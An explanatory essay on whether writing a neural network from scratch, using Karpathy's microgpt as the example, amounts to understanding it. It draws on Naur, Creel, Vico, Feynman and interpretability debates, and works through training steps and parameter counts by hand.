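# Does building a neural network from scratch teach you how it works?

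## What building a network involves and what counts as understanding it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes numbers as input, such as the brightness of pixels or codes that stand for letters, and outputs other numbers, such as the probability that a picture shows a cat or the probability of each possible next letter. Programmers write the form of the function. A procedure called training then sets the adjustable numbers by trying the function on examples and nudging each number in the direction that reduces the error. Chatbots, image classifiers and Go programs are all made this way.

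Most people who train neural networks use a machine-learning library, which does the calculus for them. Building a network from scratch means writing the network, the computation that works out how to adjust it, and the loop that repeats the adjustment, all without such a library. In *microgpt* (2026), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, fits a small language model and its training into only about 200 lines of Python, using nothing outside the standard library. The program makes up first names, letter by letter. *DS 6042 · Lab 02* (2026), a university exercise built around it, reports that the model has 4,192 adjustable numbers and is trained on a list of 32,033 real names. A network still counts as built "from scratch" if the builder uses Python and a list of names compiled by someone else.

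### The parts

The basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products (usually with one more constant, the bias) and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. In microgpt, that function turns negative sums into zero, and there are no biases. A layer is a row of neurons that all take the same inputs, and their outputs are the inputs to the next layer. The widest layer in microgpt has 64 neurons with 16 weights each. The program also has an attention step, which uses weighted sums to let the calculation at one letter draw on the letters before it. The architecture is the overall plan for how many neurons there are and how they are arranged. Training adjusts the weights, also called parameters, and the weights and architecture together determine what the network computes.

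The forward pass computes an output from an input using the current weights. In microgpt, the input is the letters of the name so far, and the output is 27 probabilities, one for each letter of the alphabet and one for the end of the name.

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output was. Here it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forward pass gave to the letter that came next, averaged over the name. The loss is close to 0 when that probability is near 1, and it grows as the probability falls. Giving all 27 symbols equal probability produces a loss of about 3.3.

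To reduce the loss, the training loop needs the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, which is how much the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. Backpropagation finds all of these slopes in a single backward pass. Each elementary step of the forward pass has a simple slope (for a product $a \times b$, the slope with respect to $a$ is $b$). The chain rule combines these by multiplying the slopes along each path and adding the results from separate paths. So microgpt records every addition and multiplication in the forward pass, and a fourteen-line function then works back through the record from the loss to the weights.

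Then each weight moves a little way downhill. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give the simplest version of the rule, which in plainer notation is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \epsilon \,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\epsilon$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Karpathy uses a refinement called Adam, which scales each step by running averages of recent slopes and of their squares. Training is the repetition of all this. The loop in microgpt runs 1,000 times with one name each time, so only about 3% of the list ever enters the calculation.

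microgpt draws its starting weights at random from a bell curve centred on zero. A computer's "random" numbers come from a fixed formula that starts from a number called the seed, which microgpt sets to 42. Running the same code on the same data with the same seed therefore produces the same network. Changing the seed to 43 changes the starting weights, the order of the training names, and the 4,192 final weights.

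### What the builder writes and what training produces

Everything described so far is the recipe: the architecture, the data, the objective that the loss expresses, the learning rule and the settings. The builder chooses all of it, and a patient reader can get through microgpt's recipe in an afternoon.

Those 200 lines don't contain the trained weights. The weights start as random numbers, and by the end of the run they hold what the network has learned about names. They are lost when the program exits because it doesn't save them. Nobody wrote down the learned algorithm, which is the procedure that the trained weights carry out.

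In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) explain why a network's code can be so much shorter than its trained weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, yet after training it has millions of weights. The code is short because architectures, loss functions and learning rules are compact ideas. The weights take far more space because they hold information about the world, which is full of facts that can't be derived from anything else. For example, no learning rule implies that balloons are rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, or that a famous song has red ones. Lillicrap and Kording draw a similar contrast between tic-tac-toe, where three rules are enough to be unbeatable despite 255,168 possible games, and Go, where nobody has found a compact set of rules for strong play. They conclude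 that people understand a network far better through the code that makes it than through its properties after training.

That argument is stronger for a large image classifier than for microgpt, which has only a few thousand weights trained on first names and may be closer to tic-tac-toe than to Go. Lillicrap and Kording also allow that someone may yet find a compact description of bigger networks. They do establish that understanding the recipe is separate from understanding the weights.

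A person can calculate the weights of a small enough network without training it, and language models can now do this too. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) had GPT-6 Astra construct small networks to a specification, with no training allowed, and it succeeded in 104 of 126 attempts. But people who build a network from scratch usually train it, and then they can't give reasons for the individual weights.

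### Four tests

People can sincerely say both "I understand it, I wrote it" and "nobody understands it" about the same network. To judge whether building a network teaches you how it works, we need to define "understand" by a test that a person can pass or fail.

The most useful starting point is older than modern neural networks and concerns ordinary software. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argues that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, and that the program text comes second. Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, took this sense of the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle: someone who has a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things on Naur's account:

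- explain how each part of the program relates to the part of the world it deals with, and the reverse
- say why each part is the way it is
- respond to a demand for a change with a modification that fits the existing design

Naur's evidence is two cases. In the first, group A wrote a good compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language, and received the full annotated text, long design notes and access to group A for advice. In several major cases group B proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure, even though the documentation discussed at length the facilities they should have used. Group A saw the problems instantly and had simple solutions that fitted the structure. About ten years later, after other programmers had taken over without group A's help, the original structure was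 still visible, but the additions had made it useless. The second case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. Programmers who had worked on it since its design found faults using their own knowledge and the annotated text. The groups who ran particular installations had full documentation but still regularly got stuck on problems that the original programmers solved easily. These are anecdotes, but they show why having the complete text is a poor test of understanding.

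Karpathy, who wrote microgpt, easily passes Naur's tests for the recipe. One line of the program rescales some numbers shortly before another line rescales them again, which looks like a mistake. His comment beside it demonstrates Naur's second ability by explaining that the step isn't redundant, because of how the slopes flow back through a shortcut around the attention step. As for the third ability, people who copied the program have adapted it successfully. One commenter on Karpathy's page replaced the names with emoji stories, and another replaced them with melodies, which the commenter admits "sound weird".

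Some choices in the recipe, however, lack a clear justification. There is no reason to choose 42 in particular, for example. The spread of the random starting weights matters a great deal, and Stein and Raidl cite an experiment by Kaiming He and colleagues (2015) in which a network trained successfully from one spread and failed to train from another. But Stein and Raidl report that there are few principled guidelines for choosing the spread, and that the choice is often guesswork.

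Naur's three questions can be asked about a single trained weight: what in the world it corresponds to, why it has its value, and how to respond to a request for a change. Saying that a thousand small steps added up to the value is true, but it would be just as true of any other value. The request for a change is the most revealing of the three. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher of science Kathleen Creel describes a case from Google, where researchers generated pictures of what an image network responded to under the label "dumbbell" and found human arms attached to the dumbbells. An ordinary programmer would go to the faulty part and fix it, but Creel notes that researchers facing this sort of problem typically retrain the network, perhaps with more pictures of dumbbells that nobody is holding. They retrain it because they can't tell which weights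 to change.

Naur could assume that a group A existed, meaning that somebody had once held the theory of the program even if the documents failed to convey it. Trained weights have no such group, and a recent reply to Naur doesn't solve that problem. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) reverses Naur's claim. Because AI coding agents retain nothing between sessions, it locates the theory of a program mainly in the code, where people can inspect and run it. That may be true of code that somebody designed, but people can also inspect and run a file of trained weights, and the file still doesn't contain the reasons behind the weights.

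Naur's list should also include predicting what the network will do in a case the person hasn't seen. Naur leaves this out, perhaps because anyone who can do the other three with an ordinary program can usually do this too. Prediction is useful as a separate test because explanations and justifications can be fluent but wrong, while a prediction can be scored against what the network does. Researchers who study explanations of AI systems already use this test, which they call simulatability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two versions, which come from earlier work by Hase and Bansal. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees one input and its output, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input.

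Anyone with the code and the weights can get the exact output by doing the forward pass on paper, which takes about four thousand multiplications per letter for microgpt. That is running the network very slowly, and it would be odd to call it understanding, so the test should not count it. Stein and Raidl take a better standard from the philosophy of science. A person should be able to recognise the characteristic consequences without exact calculation, and to intervene successfully. They apply this standard to training, but it suits the finished network equally well.

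*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls prediction necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding, since a good prediction can rest on a stable correlation that nobody has explained. Someone who has read ten thousand of microgpt's invented names could probably guess what the next hundred will look like without knowing how the program produces them. So understanding a network requires Naur's three abilities as well as prediction.

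### Knowing the code without knowing the algorithm

Besides the tests of what a person must be able to do, it helps to specify what the person knows. Creel's main proposal divides this knowledge into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data. Creel gives the example of a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays flip bits in the computer and corrupt the results. Studying the code would not reveal this corruption. For microgpt, run transparency would include knowing the random seed and which thousand names the training loop processed.

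Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. Suppose that the trained microgpt, after the letters "e", "m", "m", gives a high probability to "a". The builder can print every product and sum behind that probability and say which line of code performed each one. That is nearly complete structural transparency, but it doesn't give the builder the algorithm, meaning the rule the network is following. The rule might be that a vowel comes after a double consonant, or that "a" often comes after "m", whatever came before. Or the weights might have stored something close to the name Emma. All three rules give the same answer here but could give different answers for "zumm" or "larm". A printout of several thousand multiplications doesn't show at a glance which of them is right, or whether the network is using some mixture that has no name.

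Creel likewise points out that someone can trace the response of every neuron in an image classifier and still not know why the network classified a picture correctly or how much each neuron contributed. A footnote in the paper adds that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that is learned. The builder of microgpt has functional transparency for the learning algorithm because they wrote it.

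Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, find it strange that people know a network completely at the lowest level, yet have no obvious way to get from there to an understanding of the whole. They compare this low-level knowledge to a physicist's perfect knowledge of the fundamental particles and forces. They conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms inside networks that handle new cases well, but that extracting those algorithms takes work. It is less clear whether writing the network counts as part of that work, how much of the learned algorithm a person who wrote every line of the code understands once training has finished, and what that person would have to do to understand the rest.

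## The arguments over whether builders understand their networks

The idea that people have special knowledge of what they make is much older than computers. Maurizio Esposito, in *Vico and the Maker's Knowledge Tradition*, traces it to Hippocrates and his disciples in the fifth century BC. Giambattista Vico, a professor of rhetoric in Naples, gave one of its best-known statements in 1710, when he wrote that the Romans used *verum* (the true) and *factum* (the made) interchangeably.

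Vico was arguing against the followers of Descartes. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico (1668—1744)* explains, they thought that people could be certain about nature but not about human culture. Vico reversed this. God made nature, so only God can know it, but people made laws and institutions and can therefore know those. The reasoning rests on causes: whoever makes a thing is its cause, and so can know the truth about it. Applied to neural networks, the argument is:

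1. People can know the truth about what they make.
2. The builder of a network makes it.
3. So the builder can know the truth about the network.

The second premise is true of the code but doubtful for the weights. The builder of microgpt starts the process that produces the weights, but doesn't choose any of their final values. The word "can" also matters, because even for Vico, making something only gives people the chance to understand it. His own example was the civil world, and he didn't think its makers understood it while they were making it. On his account, legislators passed laws because they found them useful, and unknowingly did the work of divine providence. Vico had to study myths and Roman law at length to work out what people had made.

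A modern version comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, who left the sentence "What I cannot create, I do not understand" on his last blackboard at Caltech before he died in 1988. According to Scientific American's *Feynman on Biology*, synthetic biologists repeat it more than any other Feynman quotation. Esposito became interested in the subject when the J. Craig Venter Institute wrote the sentence, with "build" in place of "create", into the DNA of a synthetic bacterium.

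Feynman's sentence means that if you understand something, you can create it. It doesn't follow that someone who has written a network understands it. Brewers made good beer from reliable recipes for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive.

Feynman's sentence can also be used against the builder. Someone who wrote microgpt can create its code, but can create its 4,192 trained weights only by running the training loop. If creating the weights means working out what each one should be, the builder fails his test. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described a similar standard in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. Researchers had understood some pieces of networks well enough to write the weights by hand, which Olah called a very high standard. The largest piece they had carefully understood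 had about 50,000 weights, at a time when the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

### Whether the weights are too detailed to understand

Lillicrap and Kording's point that the world contains incompressible detail would explain why nobody can write a large network's weights by hand. To show that nobody can understand those weights either, they also need the premise that people have so far understood only what they can describe compactly. On that premise, nobody will understand the trained weights as long as they can't be compressed.

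They give Go, in contrast to tic-tac-toe, as an example of a task that is hard to compress into a few rules. They expect that any short list of rules for playing well would leave out others that would still improve your play a lot. Writers of Go manuals have long tried to come up with a short list that is enough, mostly without success.

They also appeal to the number of possible games. If a plausible game of Go has 800 moves with 100 options each, there are $100^{800} = 10^{1600}$ games, so a fact that rules out half of them still leaves $5 \times 10^{1599}$. This part of the argument is weak, because a game can be played in that many ways and still have a short solution. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The heaps can be big enough to allow more games than Go, but a player can win from any winnable position by writing the heap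 sizes in binary and always leaving an even number of 1s in each column. Go is hard to describe because nobody has found a rule like that for it.

Attempts to shrink networks are better evidence. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers couldn't readily get networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people couldn't understand the smaller versions either. Even networks that recognise handwritten digits were hard to translate into a form that people could read. Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difficulty to the richness of the world, but ten digits contain far less detail than the world does, so something else must make the digit networks hard to read.

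Even if nobody can compress a trained network, someone might still understand how it works. Nobody can compress a telephone directory into three rules, but anyone can understand how to look up a number in it. A trained network might likewise combine a huge number of arbitrary facts with a fairly simple procedure for using them, and a person could understand the procedure without knowing all the facts. Lillicrap and Kording's argument doesn't rule this out.

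They discuss a related hope from physics. Nobody can track every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure are enough to predict much of its behavior. They doubt that this approach will work for brains, because gas atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. Trained weights aren't interchangeable either. Still, they allow that someone may find an "intermediate language" for describing networks. They say a useful one would let people write high-level code that directly constructs a powerful network without training it, which is close to Feynman's test.

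SE Gyges is more pessimistic in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, predicting that if a system contained nothing wasteful, the only correct explanation of what it does would be the entire system. That would be true if the task had no short solution, but the Nim rule contains nothing wasteful and fits in a sentence.

### Grown or built

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that when a video game character says a line, a person programmed it to, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody programmed its choice of words. He quotes Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares training to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, but can't predict the plant's exact shape. Similarly, developers choose the architecture, the broad type of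 data and the training algorithm, and the network's internal mechanisms emerge from these. Developers can therefore know how they trained a network without knowing what mechanisms emerged.

The premise about who chose the weights is sound. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) explains that researchers don't know how to pick good values for a large language model in advance. The analogy with plants is less exact, and the word "grown" makes the builder sound more ignorant than they are. The builder of microgpt wrote every operation that the network performs and can print every number inside it, whereas no gardener wrote the chemistry of a leaf.

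It may also make the results sound more haphazard than they are. In the same 2021 interview, Olah said many of the same internal structures form in image networks with different architectures and training data, much as different animals have similar anatomies. If so, a person could learn what to expect inside a new network. But they would learn it by examining many trained networks, which is separate work from writing one.

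Amodei also says that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", which is too strong. The brewers are one precedent, and Gyges mentions another in medicine, where doctors use many drugs without anyone knowing exactly how they work at the molecular level. Neural networks are unusual because people have a complete list of their parts and connections and still can't explain their behaviour.

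### The case that builders do understand

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, reject this whole way of talking. "Mysterianism" is the idea that nobody can understand the human mind. The three researchers, who work at Radboud University in the Netherlands, say that it is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to extend that idea to machines that people designed. Their argument runs as follows:

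1. People know the mechanistic structure of neural networks, because they designed and built them.
2. People know what the networks are for.
3. People know the mathematical function that the networks are supposed to approximate, which maps inputs to target outputs.
4. Networks behave in ways that nobody can predict or control, but so do all computational systems, "from pendulums to databases", and experts understand those.
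5. So experts understand neural networks.

The preprint also argues that experts who understand a single neuron still understand the network when there are thousands. A neuron does much the same calculation as logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that experts understand. On this view, the unknown part is the data that the network has stored.

This argument has a lot of merit. Microgpt isn't a black box, since anyone can open it and follow the arithmetic. And being unable to predict what a system will do doesn't by itself show that you don't understand it. Physicists understand how a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) works, even though it can swing so chaotically that nobody can predict where it will be in a few minutes.

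Guest and colleagues also think that people misuse the word "understanding" to sell AI. That suspicion has some basis, since Amodei writes in his essay that Anthropic will try to apply interpretability commercially. But Lillicrap and Kording made the same claim in 2019 for a different reason, which was to persuade neuroscientists to study how brains learn.

The premises are weaker than they seem, though. For example, microgpt's training data only partly specifies the function that the network is supposed to approximate, because it gives target outputs only for names on the list. There may be no target for what follows the letters "zumm", so knowing the targets doesn't tell the builder what the network should do there, let alone what it will do.

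The pendulum comparison fits only some of the builder's knowledge. A physicist can't calculate the double pendulum's distant future, but can say without much calculation that small swings will be regular and large ones may be chaotic. The builder of microgpt similarly knows that it will never put a digit in a name, because none of its 27 symbols is a digit. But they can't tell from the code whether the network will treat "zumm" like "emm", which is a question about its general behaviour, not about one chaotic detail.

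The argument from one neuron to thousands fails for a reason that takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose that a neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and switches on when

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$$

No choice of weights makes a single neuron switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and stay off otherwise. It must be on for each input alone, so $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$, and adding these gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. It must be off when both inputs are 0, so $b \le 0$. But then $w_1 + w_2 + b$ is at least as large as $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$, so it is also positive, and the neuron wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1. Three neurons in two layers can do the task.

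A network can compute things that no single neuron can. With enough neurons, it can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as you like, so knowing that a network consists of neurons rules out very little about what it computes. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly concludes that although a single neuron in a large language model does nothing mysterious, predicting which abilities will appear as the number of weights grows is no longer practical.

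### What "mechanism" means

Critics of the preprint can accept that builders know a lot and still object that its argument skips a level of explanation. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explaining an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system is for, the algorithmic level covers the procedure it follows and how it represents information, and the implementation level covers what it is physically made of or, for a program, its code. Guest and colleagues' premises cover a network's purpose and construction, but not the algorithmic level.

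To see why the procedure matters, imagine two calculators with the same chip. One looks up answers in a table of sums that stops at 999, and the other carries digits as children learn to do at school. Only the second can add 1,000 and 1. You could ask the programmers which procedure they chose, but nobody chose the one a trained network uses.

Much of the disagreement is over what "mechanism" means. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition of a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation. It is difficult to decide what counts as a part. If the parts are neurons and the operations are multiplication and addition, then anyone with the code and the weights has the entire mechanism, and Guest and colleagues are right.

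Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who reverse-engineer trained networks, usually use "mechanism" to mean parts that do a recognisable job. Amodei gives the example of a neuron in an image network that responds to cars. It takes input from neurons that respond to wheels, and responds to wheels below the body of the car. No programmer wrote a wheel detector, and knowing how to multiply and add wouldn't lead anyone to expect one. People can therefore build a network without knowing its mechanism in this sense.

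So each side can be right in its own sense of the word. But they also have a factual disagreement about what training produces. The preprint compares neural networks to databases and says they can provide only correlations. Its critics think training can also produce procedures, and that these are part of what people don't understand.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a phenomenon called grokking, in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to succeed on examples it hasn't seen. Measures of its internal complexity typically fall at the same time, as if it had replaced the memorised answers with something more compact. The training set is the same before and after the change, so you can't tell from the data alone which method the network uses. This is evidence against the idea that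 only the data is unknown.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) reports a second kind of evidence, from ten training runs of a language model. The networks were about equally accurate, but they used one, two or at least three attention heads (attention steps that run side by side) for the same task. An engineer who knew only the design and the accuracy couldn't tell how many heads a network used. This is weaker evidence that the networks use different algorithms, since two heads might share a calculation that one head does alone in another network. But it does show that the design doesn't determine which parts of a network perform the task.

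Guest and colleagues could fairly reply that the other side hasn't settled what it means to know a mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concedes that the field still lacks a general logic for inferring mechanisms from experimental results. It is also easy to get claims about mechanisms wrong. *The price of knowing how a network computes* reports that using estimates from 100 prompts led to false claims being accepted 38% of the time when those claims were close to the borderline.

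### Two kinds of opacity

The builder knows how the network was trained, but philosophers of science distinguish this from knowing how it works. They call a network training-opaque if experts can't say, by inspecting it, how its weights came from its training data, and inference-opaque if experts can't say, by inspecting it, why in general it gives the outputs it does.

A person can understand how a model was formed without understanding what it does, and vice versa. Suppose thousands of examples adjusted a network's only two weights in an order that nobody recorded. Nobody could say how the weights got their values, but it would be easy to see what they do. A decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions, can have the opposite problem. Simple statistics over the whole dataset may explain why each branch is there, but nobody can take in a tree with a million branches.

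Writing microgpt helps the builder understand its training more than its inference. Because the seed is fixed, the builder can replay the run and record every change to every weight, about 4.2 million changes across 1,000 steps and 4,192 weights. Although this complete history is far from an explanation, it gives the builder much more to work with than the final weights alone.

Even a perfect explanation of training wouldn't, on its own, explain what the trained weights do. If microgpt's random starting weights happened to be exactly the ones training would have produced, the network would invent names in the same way. There would be just as much to explain about how it works, even though there would be no training to describe.

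Understanding how training works could still help people find the algorithm a network has learned, much as knowing about evolution helps biologists work out what an organ is for. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) expresses the hope that a theory of training, which it calls learning mechanics, will explain how and why such mechanisms form.

### Whether the contents are worth describing

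Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for simple descriptions of what a network has learned. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), argues from the history of AI. Chess researchers tried to program human understanding of the game, but a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Go followed a similar path 20 years later, with learning as well as search. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs full of knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only the methods that discover knowledge, not the knowledge itself. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and says people should stop looking for simple ways to think about them.

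If Sutton is right, the builder's ignorance of the weights matters much less, because the part worth understanding is the procedure that produces them, and the builder already understands that.

But Sutton's history is about putting knowledge into systems before they learn. The failure of hand-written chess knowledge doesn't rule out finding simple descriptions of what a system has learned. His account of computer vision also includes an exception, since modern image networks still use convolution, which applies the same small calculation all over a picture. People chose it because of the simple spatial fact that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture.

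A description can also be useful without covering everything. An engineer fixing the image network that attached arms to its dumbbells would need to find out how it connects the two, but not what it had learned about balloons.

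## What the code teaches, shown on small networks

A network with two weights is small enough to train with pencil and paper, and the steps are the ones a program follows to train a large network. Take

$$y = w_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$$

where ReLU is the function from microgpt's neurons that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the only training example is $x = 2$ with a target of 1. The weights start at $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 3$, and the loss is the square of the difference between output and target.

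### One training step by hand

In the forward pass, $w_1x$ is 1, ReLU leaves it at 1, and multiplying by $w_2$ gives an output of 3. The loss is $(3-1)^2 = 4$.

Backpropagation starts at the loss and multiplies slopes on the way back. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is $2(3-1) = 4$. The output is $w_2$ times 1, so the slope for $w_2$ is also 4. The path back to $w_1$ has more steps on it:

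$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \underbrace{4}_{\text{loss}} \times \underbrace{3}_{w_2} \times \underbrace{1}_{\text{ReLU}} \times \underbrace{2}_{x} = 24$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, $w_2$ falls by 0.04 to 2.96 and $w_1$ falls by 0.24 to 0.26. The output is now about 1.54 and the loss about 0.29.

You can check the 24 without calculus by restoring the original weights, raising $w_1$ by 0.001 and repeating the forward pass. The loss goes from 4 to 4.024036, a rise of 24.036 times the nudge. The extra 0.036 appears because the loss curves upward, and it cancels if you also nudge $w_1$ down by 0.001 and average the two slopes. Programmers test real backpropagation code this way. One commenter on Karpathy's page worked out microgpt's slopes by hand, compared them with slopes measured by nudging, and found that they differed by at most about a billionth.

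The slopes are only reliable close to the current weights. If they stayed constant over the step above, the loss would fall by $0.04 \times 4 + 0.24 \times 24 = 5.92$, which is impossible because the loss was only 4 and can't be negative. With a bigger step, using a learning rate of 0.1, $w_1$ drops to −1.9, so ReLU gives 0 and the output is 0. The loss falls from 4 to 1, but both slopes are now exactly 0, so no later step will change either weight.

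With the smaller learning rate, training settles near $w_1 = 0.17$ and $w_2 = 2.95$. The builder can easily say what this network has learned to do, which is to halve positive numbers and turn negative ones into 0. They can predict that an input of 10 will give 5, and they can make the network take a third instead of a half by lowering $w_2$ to about 1.97. They can also explain the 0.17, because the two weights must multiply to 0.5 and the starting values determined the split (starting from $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 0.5$ gives the same function with the two final weights swapped). So someone who knows the code and looks at the result understands this two-weight network by any reasonable test.

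### How microgpt works

microgpt has 4,192 weights and the same kind of training loop. It first gives each letter a code from 0 to 25, and uses 26 for a marker that both starts and ends a name. "Emma" becomes 26, 4, 12, 12, 0, 26. These codes are only labels, and Karpathy notes that they might as well be emoji. The program therefore uses each code to look up a row of 16 adjustable numbers, the letter's embedding. It adds a second row of 16 that depends on the position in the name, then rescales the total so that its entries have a typical size of 1.

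Next comes attention, which is the only place where earlier letters can affect the calculation. The program multiplies the 16 numbers by three different tables of weights to get three new lists: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It then compares the current letter's query with the key of every letter so far, including its own:

$$s_t = \frac{q \cdot k_t}{\sqrt{d}} \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} \qquad \text{output} = \sum_t a_t v_t$$

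The first formula multiplies matching entries of the query and the key, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the lists' length $d$, which keeps long lists from producing huge scores. The second, the softmax function, uses exponentials to make every score positive, then divides so that the results add up to 1. The third formula blends the values in those proportions.

*DS 6042 · Lab 02* works through an example with lists of only two numbers. The sequence so far is the start marker, "a" and "b", and the query for "b" is (−0.22, 0.35).

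| Symbol | Key | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | (0.30, 0.10) | −0.02 | 0.98 | 0.30 | (0.20, −0.30) |
| a | (−0.10, 0.40) | 0.11 | 1.12 | 0.34 | (0.50, 0.20) |
| b | (−0.37, 0.37) | 0.15 | 1.16 | 0.36 | (−0.24, 0.84) |

For the start marker, $-0.22 \times 0.30 + 0.35 \times 0.10 = -0.031$, and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives −0.02. The exponential of that is 0.98, and the three exponentials add up to 3.26, so the marker's share is 0.98 / 3.26 = 0.30. The first number in the output is $0.30 \times 0.20 + 0.34 \times 0.50 + 0.36 \times (-0.24)$, or about 0.14, and the second is 0.28. Programmers usually call the shares "attention weights", which is confusing because the program computes them again for every letter instead of storing them.

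The shares in this example are nearly equal because the lab filled the tables with small, made-up numbers. An untrained microgpt also roughly averages whatever came before. Training can make the shares very uneven, so that one earlier letter makes up most of the blend.

microgpt has four attention heads, each working on 4 of the 16 numbers. It reads a name one letter at a time, so later letters have no keys yet and can't influence the prediction. Joseph (2026), in *MiniGPT*, describes a larger network trained on Shakespeare and written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library. That program handles all the positions at once, so Joseph had to block the later ones by setting their scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a share of 0.

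After attention, microgpt mixes the four heads' outputs through another table and adds the result to the 16 numbers it had before. A layer of 64 neurons follows. Another table turns their outputs back into 16 numbers, and the program adds these in as well. A last table produces 27 scores, which softmax turns into probabilities for the next symbol.

The training code contains details that a general explanation would probably leave out, such as the plus sign in `+=`. If $L = ab + a$, with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, then $a$ affects $L$ by two routes, and the slope of $L$ with respect to $a$ is $3 + 1 = 4$. Karpathy's code uses `+=` to add the slopes from separate routes. With a plain `=`, the slope computed second would overwrite the first, and the program would give a slope of 3 without raising an error.

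Another is how Adam behaves on its first step. Adam divides its running average of the slopes by the square root of its running average of their squares. After one step, each average contains a single slope, so the division leaves only the slope's sign. Every weight with a nonzero slope therefore moves by almost exactly 0.01, however steep the slope is. In the two-weight network, Adam would move both weights by 0.01 even though one slope is six times the other.

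To invent a name, the program starts with the marker, computes the 27 probabilities, uses them to pick a symbol at random, and feeds that symbol back in to get the next one. It stops when it picks the marker again or reaches 16 letters. The program divides the scores by a "temperature" of 0.5 before the softmax. Since $e^{s/0.5} = (e^s)^2$, this squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. A choice between two symbols at 60% and 40% becomes 69% and 31%, so the invented names are more conventional than they would be with the unadjusted probabilities.

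### What the builder can work out before running it

Anyone who has written these tables can count the weights in them.

| Part | Size | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Letter embeddings | 27 × 16 | 432 |
| Position embeddings | 16 × 16 | 256 |
| Attention (query, key, value, mixing) | 4 × 16 × 16 | 1,024 |
| 16 numbers to 64 neurons | 64 × 16 | 1,024 |
| 64 neurons back to 16 numbers | 16 × 64 | 1,024 |
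| Final scores | 27 × 16 | 432 |
| Total | | 4,192 |

For $V$ symbols, $B$ positions, lists of $d$ numbers and $L$ layers, the total number of parameters is $2Vd + Bd + 12Ld^2$. The formula also works for bigger networks of this type. Joseph's smaller version has 65 symbols, 128 positions, lists of 128 numbers and four layers, so the formula gives 819,456. Joseph reports 826,433, and the extra 6,977 are the biases and rescaling constants that microgpt leaves out.

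The builder can also predict that the loss will start near $\ln 27 = 3.30$, because small random weights give all 27 symbols roughly equal probability. Karpathy's run began at 3.3660, and the builder can predict part of the gap too. Random weights with a spread of 0.08 give the final scores a spread of about $0.08 \times \sqrt{16} = 0.32$, and unequal scores raise the expected loss by about half the square of that spread, or 0.05. This brings the prediction to 3.35, and chance variation in the first name can easily account for the rest. Joseph's network has 65 symbols, and its loss started close to 4.20, where $\ln 65$ is 4.17. Karpathy recommends this check in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), since a wrong starting loss reveals a mistake before training begins.

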